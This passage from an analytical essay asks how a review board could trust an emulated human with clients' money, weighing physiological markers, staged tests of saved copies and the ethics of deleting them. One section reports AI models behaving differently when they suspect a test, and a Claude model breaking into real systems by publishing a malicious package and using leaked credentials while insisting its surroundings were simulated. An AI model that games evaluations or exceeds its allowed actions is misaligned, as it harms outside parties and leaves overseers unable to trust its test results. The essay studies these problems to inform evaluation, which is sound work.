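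The board might look for a human situation that resembles C, such as being offered a promotion for hiding a loss. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page, quotes a forum comment that gives one reason to doubt such comparisons. The comment suggests that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and that they often stop being friendly when they gain a lot of power. If so, good conduct among equals would be poor evidence of how someone would treat people who cannot retaliate. The comment offers no data, though studies of people in positions of power are relevant to its claim.

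Wei Dai (2018) makes a more radical argument in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, a problem called distributional shift, and Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Advanced AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their values "no longer apply or give essentially random answers". In the comments, Wei Dai went further and suggested that people probably behave sensibly only within a small and poorly defined range of situations, and often behave badly outside it.

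The post is about people helped by AI systems, but the argument applies at least as well to emulations. To show where moral intuition fails, Wei Dai elsewhere imagines a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Wei Dai asks whether the player may shut the game down after saving its state, and whether it matters if the player never means to restart it or if identical creatures are running on other machines. An emulation with the authority to pause its own copies would face such questions at work.

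In the A and B example, each person has a stable character, and circumstances determine how it shows. If Wei Dai is right, the problem is larger than a reversed marker, because a kind person's values may not reliably guide them in an unfamiliar situation. Kind and callous emulations could then behave equally badly. The AUC of any marker would move toward 0.5 while the overall rate of harm rose, and a board that rejected every applicant with a bad file would prevent very little of that harm.

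Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they do not know, so they should be able to notice when a situation is strange. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but thought it less obvious that careful reasoning would. Wei Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as when people persuade themselves of what they already want to believe, and that some arguments are extremely persuasive but wrong. Shah mostly accepted this, but added that explicit reasoning "has generalized well to environments far outside of the ancestral environment", whereas machine-learning systems can fail on inputs very close to their training data.

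Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked what the comparison added to the accepted fact that people behave badly in some situations. He agreed that pressure can corrupt people's values, and described the remaining disagreement as a mild one about which problems most deserve work. Neither reply defends the idea that human character stays reliable in every situation.

The arousal behind skin conductance and heart rate is closer to quick, intuitive reactions than to deliberate thought. If Shah is right that reasoning carries over to new surroundings and intuition does not, the markers may be measuring the part of a person that carries over worst. Good reasoning also does not imply good intentions, since a swindler can think clearly in a strange place too. Another participant in the discussion took the opposite view to Shah's and regarded gut feeling as the check on reasoning, because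 people can use a grand theory to justify mass killing yet instinctively recoil from it. On that view, a weak emotional response could matter more in an emulation than in a man whose neighbours and employer also restrain him.

Wei Dai proposes avoiding the shift by letting an emulated person live in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company. In terms of the formula, the operator would choose P\*(z | M) to match the lives in which researchers tested the marker. No one has that much control over a released prisoner's circumstances. The board could therefore use the file by approving the emulation for a single copy, at ordinary speed, with colleagues and a boss.

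Such limits would make an emulation much less valuable to a company, and they may also leave out something that matters to good judgment. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agrees that the problems are real but would often trust people who have a stake in a situation over sheltered people reasoning about it from a distance. Christiano replied in the discussion that the sheltered people could choose whatever experiences they thought would improve their judgment, and Shah accepted the point. But each unfamiliar experience would take them further from the conditions in which anyone had tested a marker.

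### The people whom studies miss

The critic's case also applies to the people studied, and part of the problem arises before anyone is scanned. Althaus and Baumann argue that people diagnosed with conditions such as psychopathy or antisocial personality disorder are "probably unrepresentative of the most dangerous individuals". People usually get such a diagnosis after severe personal problems or a crime. Malevolent people who control their impulses have no reason to see a therapist and generally avoid conviction, and the cleverest may fake a very different personality. Althaus and Baumann quote Kaja Perina, who notes that most studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, so researchers can only guess about successful psychopaths.

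This matters for any predictor trained on diagnosed cases, because it learns what those cases have in common. In another invented example, there are 100 callous people, half of them impulsive and half self-controlled. The courts convict 40 of the impulsive ones and five of the self-controlled ones. Researchers train a predictor on the convicts, and because most of them are impulsive, it detects 80 percent of impulsive callous people but only 20 percent of self-controlled ones. It detects 33 of the 45 convicts, or 73 percent, and the researchers publish that figure. Among the 55 unconvicted callous people, it detects 17, or 31 percent. If a company accepted only templates with clean records, any callous people among them would come from this second group.

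Studying only convicts can also distort how traits relate to each other. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this effect, called Berkson's paradox, with two independent coins. Once we learn that at least one came up tails, the coins are no longer independent, because if the first is heads the second must be tails. Knowing that someone was convicted can have the same effect. If either callousness or impulsiveness can get a man convicted, a prisoner who is not impulsive is more likely to be callous than one who is, even if the two traits are unrelated outside prison. A brain measure that seems to track callousness among prisoners might then partly be tracking self-control. Pearl and Bareinboim treat errors from how a sample is chosen as a separate problem from transport, and a board using prison data would have to deal with both.

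The first objection applies only partly to the prison study by Radecki and colleagues, because its brain measures predicted callousness and not impulsiveness. But every man in the study was in prison, so the result cannot show whether surface area would identify a callous man who had kept his temper, stayed out of court and volunteered to be scanned.

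## The view that testing copies would replace the markers

If the board could watch what the emulation does with other people's money, it would have little reason to argue about prisoners' brain scans. The operator could save the emulation's state, start a copy, leave it alone with an account that seems unmonitored, and see whether it steals. On this view, a slow pulse or a weak cingulate response has only ever been a substitute for this experiment, which nobody can run on a living person.

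In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition among emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members accept deletion when it serves the group. Such a group has to know which copies it can trust, so Shulman suggests putting them through "exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of their emulation software". The proposal takes up one paragraph, but it is easy to work out how it would apply to the board's case.

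### From a saved file to daily work

The operator saves the emulation at a chosen moment, such as a morning when it is rested. Every copy started from that file begins with the same motives, loyalties and memories. The operator starts a large number of copies and puts each in a different situation. One finds a client's account that no auditor looks at. Another has a boss who wants to hide a loss. A third learns that the operator will delete it unless it signs a false report. Observers record what each copy does, may also inspect its internal states while it decides, and delete the test copies afterward.

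If the results satisfy the board, new copies of the Monday file go to work. Because experience could change a copy's values, Shulman also proposes that the operator delete each working copy after a short period and start another from the same file, so that no copy has more than a day or so of experience beyond that of the mind the board tested. Shulman expects the members of a superorganism to consent to this.

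No study of living people can do the same, because nobody can return a man to the state he was in before a test. By the second temptation, he is older and remembers the first. Aharoni and colleagues could follow each of their 96 prisoners through only one release. They learned what share of the men with weak cingulate responses were rearrested, but not how often any one of those men would have reoffended if released a hundred times. Copies would let the board estimate that rate for this emulation. The operator could also rerun the same morning with one change, such as a visible camera, and attribute any difference in conduct to the camera. Salamon describes the advantage as being able to "test and retest somebody, booting them up from the beginning again".

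Staged tests would also partly answer the objection that markers fail in circumstances nobody has lived in. The operator could offer to duplicate a copy a thousand times if it bends a rule, and see what it does the same day.

The right trait to test for is less obvious. Shulman's superorganism needs loyal copies, but a copy that passes every loyalty test might also obey a crooked operator without hesitation. Shulman recognises this danger, noting that identical, reliable copies could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Restarting a copy from a saved file preserves its bad motives as well as its good ones. A board that wants to protect clients would have to test copies with dishonest orders and fail those that obey.

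### What replacement costs

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He doubts that the benefits of the whole arrangement outweigh its drawbacks, though he does not deny that tests would reveal something about a copy's loyalties. Copies that keep returning to one saved file cannot build on what they learn. If different copies adapt to different jobs, they may be hard to merge into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also points out that evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably weaken some other trait, perhaps mental agility.

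Hanson also doubts that values occupy a separate part of a large mind, where someone could check them cheaply. Finding and removing differences in values "might in general be quite expensive". Property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values work together, and he thinks they would deliver most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared motives. He does expect that workers doing similar tasks will often be copies of one intensively trained emulation, in which case one round of tests could cover a whole workforce at the start.

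Forgetting would be a serious problem for an emulation that manages money, because it needs to remember its clients. Shulman allows for saving a new state after a copy has learned something useful, but nobody would have tested the mind in the new file. If the operator saved a new state every month, the board would have to repeat its tests every month or assume that a month's work had not changed the emulation's motives. The operator could instead keep the Monday file and give each fresh copy written notes about the clients. The tests would then have to include realistic notes, since a working copy could use its notes to pass a plan to its successors.

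### What a clean record proves

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an exact copy given the same input and the same seed will behave the same way every time. Running it 3,000 times under those conditions gives the board no more information than running it once. The board learns something new only when the operator changes the situation or the noise, which is the small random fluctuations in the simulated neurons.

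Rerunning a copy with only the noise changed shows how firmly a decision was settled. If the copy returns a lost wallet in one run but keeps it in 60 of 100 reruns, the first run was misleading. Reruns have exposed a similar problem in present-day AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. One model stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real, which looked reassuring. But when researchers restarted it from points in the recorded run, it continued the attack in most reruns.

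Suppose now that the trials differ enough to count as independent, and that a copy does harm in each with probability p. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record cannot rule out 0.1 percent, and at that rate a million uses of the saved file would bring 1,000 harmful acts. To push the bound down to one in a million, the board would need about three million clean trials.

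Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 situations, each run 100 times with different noise. If the situation almost entirely determines what the copy does, the board has about 30 independent trials, and the bound is near 10 percent. A standard rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per situation and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike those runs are. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 runs count as about 144 independent trials, and the bound is near 2 percent.

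The bound also covers only situations like those in the tests. Suppose that 99 percent of the emulation's work resembles the tests and 1 percent does not. In a million uses, the clean record limits harm in the familiar part to about 990 acts. It places no limit on harm in the other 10,000 uses, all of which could go wrong. Anthropic's routine tests before release failed to warn of the break-ins for a similar reason. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules, which is roughly what its models met. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, states more generally that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

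In the situations it covers, a long clean record would still far outweigh the markers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of volunteers are thieves, who take the money in 1 percent of staged temptations, and that the rest never take it. A pulse in the slowest tenth is about 1.4 times as common among antisocial people as among others. If the thieves are typical of antisocial people, a pulse that slow raises the probability that a volunteer is a thief from 5 to 6.9 percent. After 300 clean, independent trials, the probability is about 0.4 percent for a volunteer with a slow pulse and 0.3 percent without that information, so the pulse now adds about 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.9.

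### A copy that suspects a test

That calculation assumes a thief steals as readily in a test as at work. If he suspects the board is watching, he may leave the money alone.

Restoring the saved state before each trial keeps a copy from remembering earlier trials, but the copy can still work out during a trial that it is being tested. It wakes with the template's memories, which include volunteering for a scan at a company that has to satisfy a review board. It may also notice that a colleague repeats himself or that the bank's website has too few pages. Because all the copies start with the same thoughts, they may, without communicating, reach the same plan, such as behaving well until they see something that no tester could fake.

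An operator could make the simulated setting more realistic, but a great temptation would still be suspicious because it rarely arises in ordinary use. If a real chance to take a large sum without being seen comes up once in 10,000 uses, it will arise about 100 times in a million uses, while the board may have staged it 3,000 times. A copy that knew these figures would put the probability of a test at about 97 percent, however convincing the office looked.

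An emulation's suspicion that it is being tested would not spoil the forecast if that suspicion were just as strong at work. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an emulation whose makers repeatedly trick her into believing that she has escaped into the real world. They then offer her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies, and erase her memory afterward. Bradley and Saad note that the company could also leave Emma unsure, once she is at work, whether she is still in training. An emulation that can never tell training from work has a reason to behave well in both, so the danger lies in one that can tell them apart.

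The operator could narrow the gap by building tests from real work. It could record everything that reaches a working copy in a day, restart the copy from that morning's state, and replay the day with a single email changed. The copy would see real clients and real prices until it did something it had not done the first time. From then on, the record would contain no replies to its actions, and the operator would have to invent them.

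If some copies see through the tests, the markers regain some of their value. Suppose half the thieves in the example recognise every staged temptation and behave. After 300 clean trials, the probability that a volunteer is a thief is 3.7 percent given a slow pulse, compared with 2.7 percent without the pulse reading. Further trials could never bring the first figure below about 3.6 percent. The marker helps because it comes from the template's medical file, which the emulation's good behaviour cannot change.

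### What AI models do when they suspect a test

Developers of AI models already face this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the safety report that OpenAI published with two new models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of knowing that it was being evaluated, while the two performed similarly on most tests of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

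Experiments on earlier models indicate that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a FAR.AI talk, describes a model whose covert misbehaviour increased after its reasoning about being tested was removed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports a similar result from Anthropic, whose researchers suppressed the internal signs that the model had recognised a test. In some cases it then misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising the tests explained only part of its good record.

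The break-ins that Anthropic assessed involve the opposite error. Anthropic's partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports a follow-up test in which researchers showed separate instances of the model the same evidence piece by piece. Those instances took 79 percent of it as a sign of a real system, compared with 1 percent in the model's reasoning during the incident.

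When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model was biased toward interpretations that let it finish its task. The company also regrets that it first reported its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. A board that asked each copy after a trial whether it had suspected anything would also risk mistaking what the copy said for what it had believed.

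The belief that one is being tested can therefore make conduct better or worse. OpenAI describes another way this belief can mislead, in which a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. A board could not simply make a fixed allowance for good behaviour under observation.

Failures in a staged test are also hard to interpret. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model committed a severely harmful act about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. An emulation that takes the money because it has correctly guessed that the client does not exist may be unwilling to steal from a real one. It may also be using the guess as an excuse to steal, which would be dangerous if it ever mistook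 a real client for a simulated one.

More realistic tests help to some extent. Researchers at Anthropic rewrote test scenarios to make them more plausible and added a check for realism, and both changes made the models less likely to detect that they were being tested.

None of these rates applies to an emulated person. Language models train on enormous numbers of artificial exercises, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. A human template has lived his whole life in the real world and would probably assume the opposite, at least until he learned that he was software. Mythos 5 also had instructions to attack a target, which few employees receive. And the models write out much of their reasoning, so testers have a partial record of their suspicions, which they would lack for a person who suspected a trick without putting it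 into words. The parallel supports the narrower conclusion that a capable mind can infer from its surroundings that it is being tested, and that this can change what it does.

### Consent and harm

Testing on this scale would also take years of somebody's life. If each of 3,000 trials lasts an eight-hour working day, the copies live through about 2.7 subjective years in total, and each copy is deleted at the end of its trial. Three million trials would take about 2,700 subjective years. Emma's makers run her for about ten million subjective years before any customer uses her, which takes just under two calendar years.

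Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment would seriously wrong an emulation that merits moral consideration. Common-sense morality holds that destroying a person is a grave wrong, and the company cannot plead self-defence when it created the danger. Emma's makers put her through betrayal, bereavement and social exclusion to see whether she still behaves well. They also have to deceive her constantly, because the tests work poorly if she recognises them. Bradley and Saad say that nobody has shown how to combine safe and decent treatment, though they do not claim it is impossible. Salamon also concedes that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing.

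Bradley and Saad doubt that consent, the obvious remedy, would work for Emma. Her makers build her from the averaged scans of thousands of people, so nobody exists who could consent before the process starts. Deceiving her also conflicts with informed consent. Bradley and Saad would require stronger evidence of consent than for ordinary medical care because the treatment is not mainly for her benefit, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

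The board's emulation is in a better position, because its template could read a contract before his scan. Hanson makes the related point that a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists. But the template would be agreeing for thousands of successors, any of whom might change their minds once they faced deletion. His signature would also make the tests worse, because every copy would remember agreeing to deceptive trials and would think of that when it found an unguarded account. If the operator erased the memory, the copies would no longer know they had consented.

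Some people might not mind having their copies deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that he dies. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might regard the deletion of a day-old copy as no worse than a night out that he cannot remember. Shulman also imagines a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. A company that needed people's consent to delete their copies would end up with an unusual group of templates. Some would be devoted to a cause, and others might not care what happens to a frightened copy, which would be a concern in a candidate for power over other people.

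The most informative tests may be the hardest to justify. To find out how the emulation treats people who cannot retaliate, the operator has to give it power over somebody. If the test subjects under its power are also emulations, the test creates real victims. If they are simple programs, the copy may notice, and the board would again have to guess what its conduct means. Saving the test copies instead of deleting them would still leave ethical problems. Bradley and Saad point out that storing copies reduces the wrong of destruction by adding to the wrong of creation, and that somebody would still have to decide what eventually happens to the backups.

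An ethics committee might therefore allow only a few short and fairly gentle trials. If 30 trials are clean, the upper bound on the rate of harm is still about 10 percent, even in the situations tested. In the example with 5 percent thieves, if none of them sees through the tests, the probability that the volunteer is a thief would be 5.2 percent if the board knows about his slow pulse and 3.7 percent if it has no pulse reading. The board would therefore still want his medical file.

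## Whether the markers are causes, and what happens without a body

How much weight the two findings in the template's file deserve depends on why each is correlated with offending in living people. A slow pulse might itself make a man more likely to commit crimes, or something else in him, such as a nervous system that reacts weakly to threats, might cause both. A parole officer can ignore the difference, because a living man's pulse predicts crime equally well either way. But an engineer can set an emulation's pulse to any number, so the board has to consider which explanation is right.

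Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all men have a quiet nervous system. Of these men, 80 percent have a slow pulse and 15 percent offend. Of the other men, 20 percent have a slow pulse and 5 percent offend. The pulse has no effect on offending, yet 13 percent of men with a slow pulse offend (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5), compared with 7 percent of the rest. Now an engineer emulates all of them and gives every emulation a pulse of 50. If their circumstances stay the same, 10 percent will offend, and the same would be true at a pulse of 80. The simulated pulse therefore can't predict who will offend. A doctor's old record of each man's own pulse still can, with 13 percent of the slow-pulse group offending and 7 percent of the rest, because the quiet nervous system was copied with the brain.

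If a slow heartbeat itself caused offending, slowing the simulated heart would make an emulation more dangerous, and the board would have to inspect the heart-rate setting as carefully as anything in the file.

### A genetic test of heart rate

Karwatowska and colleagues used a method called Mendelian randomisation to test whether heart rate affects antisocial behaviour. Some genetic variants slow the heart slightly and others speed it up. Children inherit these variants largely by chance, so inheritance works a little like a clinical trial that randomly assigns people to slower or faster hearts at conception. If a slow heart causes antisocial behaviour, people who inherited the slowing variants should be more antisocial on average.

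Researchers can take each genetic variant's estimated effect on heart rate from one study and its estimated effect on antisocial behaviour from another, even if the studies had different participants. Dividing the second effect by the first gives an estimate of how much one extra heartbeat per minute changes antisocial behaviour. The final result is the average of these estimates across all the variants, with more weight on the more precise ones. The method assumes that the variants do affect heart rate, that they have no link with background conditions that influence both heart rate and behaviour, and that they affect behaviour only through heart rate.

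The heart-rate data came from 458,835 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the data on antisocial behaviour from 85,359 people in a group of pooled studies. The two sets had 300 usable genetic variants in common. Karwatowska and colleagues dropped eight because of ambiguous coding and 14 because they were more strongly associated with behaviour than with heart rate, which left 278. The estimated effect of one extra beat per minute on antisocial behaviour was −0.0004, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.004. If heart rate had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 84 percent of the time (p = 0.841). Five other ways of combining the variants also gave no sign of an effect. As a check on the method, the researchers confirmed that heart-rate variants predicted beat-to-beat variability, as they should.

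Comparing the genetic study's interval with the association reported in observational studies helps show whether the study was too small to find an effect. The pooled difference of d = −0.20 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.10 if the two groups are of equal size. With a standard deviation of about 11 beats, ten fewer beats per minute would then go with about 0.09 standard deviations more antisocial behaviour. If one unit on the genetic study's behaviour scale is also one standard deviation, its interval excludes any effect larger than 0.04 per ten beats. In that case, the study would very probably have detected a causal effect as large as the whole observed association, but it could easily have missed one a third of that size.

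Karwatowska and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons. They describe 85,359 people as a relatively small sample for this kind of genetic study and say it may have lacked the power to detect small effects, though they doubt that such effects would be useful in diagnosis or treatment. Their measure of behaviour also combined violent and sexual crimes with milder delinquency. A recent meta-analysis found the strongest association with heart rate among the most violent offenders and people with psychopathy, and a broad average could hide an effect confined to these groups. The people who supplied the heart-rate data were also older than those who supplied the behavioural data, so the study might have missed an effect limited to adolescence. The uncertainty about extreme violence is less worrying for an emulation that will manage money than for one that will work as a prison guard.

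### Why a pulse might predict without causing

Researchers have two main explanations for the association. According to the fearlessness hypothesis, a slow resting pulse reflects a weak response to unpleasant events. Someone who barely reacts to punishment does not learn to expect it, and so repeats the behaviour that led to it. According to the sensation-seeking hypothesis, very low arousal feels unpleasant, and some people relieve it with risky or antisocial activities.

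In both accounts, heart rate is mostly a sign of what the nervous system is doing, so the genetic result is limited evidence about them. Some heart-rate variants may act on the heart muscle without changing how the brain responds to threats, and a test based on such variants would show no effect even if low arousal in the brain did lead to crime. Karwatowska and colleagues repeated the analysis with variants linked to heart rate variability, which reflects the nervous system more directly because it depends partly on the vagus nerve's control of the heart. They again found no effect on antisocial behaviour, though the genetic study of variability covered only 53,174 people.

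The best evidence that sensation seeking helps explain the link between a slow pulse and antisocial behaviour comes from a British birth cohort. *Low resting heart rate, sensation seeking and the course of antisocial behaviour* (Hammerton, Heron and colleagues, 2018) analysed 4,046 young people whose resting pulse was measured at about age 12. At 14 they answered questions about their appetite for intense experiences, and from 15 to 21 they reported which of eight kinds of antisocial act they had committed in the past year. A pulse slower by ten beats per minute was associated with 0.08 more kinds of act at age 15, when the average was about one. Sensation seeking accounted for 0.06 of that 0.08, but only 0.01 after the researchers also adjusted for factors such as exercise, early smoking and the parents' criminal record. They found no overall effect of pulse on antisocial behaviour in early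 adulthood.

This analysis assumes that a slow pulse, or the low arousal behind it, leads to sensation seeking. A brain trait that produced both the slow pulse and the appetite for excitement could give the same figures, and Karwatowska and colleagues mention sensation seeking as a possible common cause of this kind. Raine and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. Heart rate statistically accounted for 47 percent of the relation between vagal control and antisocial behaviour in the Pittsburgh boys they studied, but they call for experiments that stimulate the vagus nerve before concluding that one causes the other.

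In large cohort studies, a slow pulse precedes violence. Murray, Hallal and colleagues (2016), in *Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence*, followed children born in the Brazilian city of Pelotas in 1993 and had complete data on crime for 3,618 of them at 18. Among males with a pulse in the lowest quarter at age 15, 34 percent committed a violent crime in late adolescence, compared with 20 percent of those in the highest quarter. Adjusting for income, the mother's mental health, exercise and other factors made little difference. For females, pulse at 11 or 15 did not clearly predict violence, although a slow pulse at 18 was associated with more of it. The Swedish study of more than 700,000 men found an association in the same direction as the one for Brazilian males. However, a common cause can act long before a child's first pulse reading, so the order of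 events does not show whether a slow pulse causes violence.

Nobody has identified that common cause. Two earlier studies, one of twins and one of other relatives, attributed the whole association to genes that affect both heart rate and conduct. Karwatowska and colleagues looked for this overlap in common genetic variants and found a genetic correlation of only 0.057, which they could not distinguish from zero. Rarer variants might account for the difference. Karwatowska and colleagues also suspect that weak research exaggerates the association. In one recent meta-analysis, 61 percent of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, and in another, 77 percent of the effect sizes were not adjusted for other factors.

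The board would therefore probably learn nothing from a simulated pulse of 50 or 80 if an engineer had picked the number. The template's own pulse might keep its weak predictive value if the common cause is something in his brain. Less of the association would carry over if his pulse was slow because he ran every morning, or if the association came partly from some feature of people's lives that the original studies left out. A pulse that the emulated brainstem controls through a simulated vagus nerve falls between these cases. Nobody would have chosen that number directly, so it could still reflect how the template's nervous system behaved, as long as the rest of the simulated body was realistic.

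### Crimes that begin after brain damage

The cingulate response is harder to separate from conduct, because the neurons that produce it are part of the emulation. Still, a weak response could accompany antisocial conduct without causing it. *Born this way?* found that only 17 of 50 studies of psychopathy and related traits measured anything about people's environment, even though neglect and abuse in childhood can change how the brain develops. A cruel childhood might weaken a man's response to his own mistakes and separately teach him to exploit other people. An emulation of him would have both effects, so the weak response would remain a warning sign, but strengthening it would not make the emulation less willing to exploit people.

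Brain injuries offer better evidence about causes, because doctors can sometimes compare a person before and after the damage. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose conduct reportedly changed after an iron rod passed through his frontal lobes in 1848. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, reports that damage to the lower and middle parts of the frontal lobes can make people indifferent to moral rules and victims, and that damage before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour.

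Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, collected 17 published cases in which previously normal people began committing crimes after a brain lesion. The lesions affected areas including the middle and underside of the frontal lobes and several parts of the temporal lobes, but no single region was damaged in every case. They used brain scans of healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with each damaged spot. All 17 lesions had links to one network, which includes regions involved in moral judgment, weighing rewards and understanding other people's minds, but not the regions for empathy or cognitive control. They found the same pattern in 23 further cases where the crime probably, but not certainly, followed the damage.

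Neuroscience News' *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior* describes a 2025 study by Kletenik and colleagues that compared 17 people whose crimes began after brain damage with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression. The lesions linked to crime more often crossed the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins areas involved in emotion to areas involved in decisions. Filley (2026), one of the researchers, argues in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* that the order of events suggests the damage helped cause the crimes. He also stresses that many people with such damage never commit a violent crime and that most criminals do not have it.

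A connectome would show this bundle directly, including whether the engineers had copied it correctly. If a tracing error cut the right uncinate fasciculus, the emulation could have a brain injury that its template never had, and the template's medical records would not show it.

Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, assembled 61 cases of new aggression or related behaviour after a lesion and sorted them by the regions to which the damaged spot normally connects. In 14 cases the spot was linked to the anterior cingulate, the region in the template's file. In the other 47 it was linked to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower middle surface of the frontal lobes. Five people in the cingulate group (36 percent) had a recorded crime, compared with 25 (53 percent) in the ventromedial group. The cingulate network closely resembled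 the one for akinetic mutism, a condition in which people almost stop speaking and moving of their own accord. Miller and colleagues associate the cingulate network with disturbed motivation and the ventromedial network with a loss of inhibition.

The study offers some support for treating the cingulate as part of a causal chain. But where the case reports gave enough detail, most of the aggression was impulsive or a reaction to provocation, which differs from the conduct the board fears, such as quietly emptying a client's account. A lesion is also a far bigger change than a somewhat below-average response. Destroying part of a circuit can change a person's character even if ordinary differences in that circuit between healthy people have little effect.

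### Doubts about the lesion maps

Case reports are a biased sample. An expert commenting on the work by Darby and colleagues for the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors tend to write up a lesion only when it seems to explain the behaviour, and that many similar lesions without these effects probably never reach a journal. To estimate risk, researchers would need to know how many people with the same damage lived peacefully. Michael Fox, who worked on the 2018 study, told the Harvard Gazette (2017), "We don't yet know the predictive value of this approach."

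*Forensic neuropathology* (2026) describes the case of Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966 and had asked in a note for doctors to examine his brain. They found a small tumour pressing on the amygdala, which helps regulate fear and aggression, but most of the experts involved said that nobody could establish a connection between the tumour and the killings.

The mapping method itself has come under attack. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reduce it to a short formula:

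map = Σ(M × C).

Here C is a table showing how closely each brain region's activity follows every other region's in healthy people, and M records which regions each patient's lesion damaged. In effect, the method adds up the rows of C that match the lesions. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the total will look much like the sum of all the rows, whatever symptom the patients had. For several conditions, randomly moving the lesions around the brain produced maps that correlated at 0.73 to 0.95 with the originals.

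The objection matters especially for the template's marker. Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-examined 102 published maps for many different conditions and found that regions such as the insula, the anterior cingulate and the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74 percent of them. The cingulate network that Miller and colleagues found includes all three. Some of that network may therefore reflect how well connected these regions are in everyone, rather than anything specific to aggression.

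As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues compared their cases with 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms, and the connection to the cingulate still stood out. In *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports that Fox and Shan Siddiqi, another leading user of the method, think such comparisons answer the criticism. Van den Heuvel disagrees, because every map still comes from the same table. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Askham also mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's impairments after a stroke, which gives reason to doubt that it could predict conduct.

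*The origins of evil* reanalysed Darby and colleagues' 17 lesions using brain activity during tasks and found only weak overlap between the individual maps, at most 29.4 percent. These doubts apply less to the finding about the uncinate fasciculus, because part of that study checked directly whether the lesions crossed the bundle, but the finding still depends on 17 cases. The best-supported conclusion is that damage to the circuits joining the frontal and temporal lobes can sometimes make a law-abiding person antisocial. None of the lesion studies tests whether a weak cingulate response to errors makes an otherwise healthy man steal.

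### Stimulating a healthy brain

Researchers can also change brain activity with transcranial direct current stimulation. Electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through part of the brain, usually for about 20 minutes, which makes the neurons there more likely to fire. A control group wears the same electrodes but receives sham stimulation. If weak frontal activity causes aggression, real stimulation of the frontal region should reduce aggression.

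*A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) pooled 93 results from 25 such experiments. The average difference in anger and aggression was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.24. Leaving out one extreme study changed the average to −0.11, which was still not clearly different from zero. Separate analyses of three frontal areas also found no effect.

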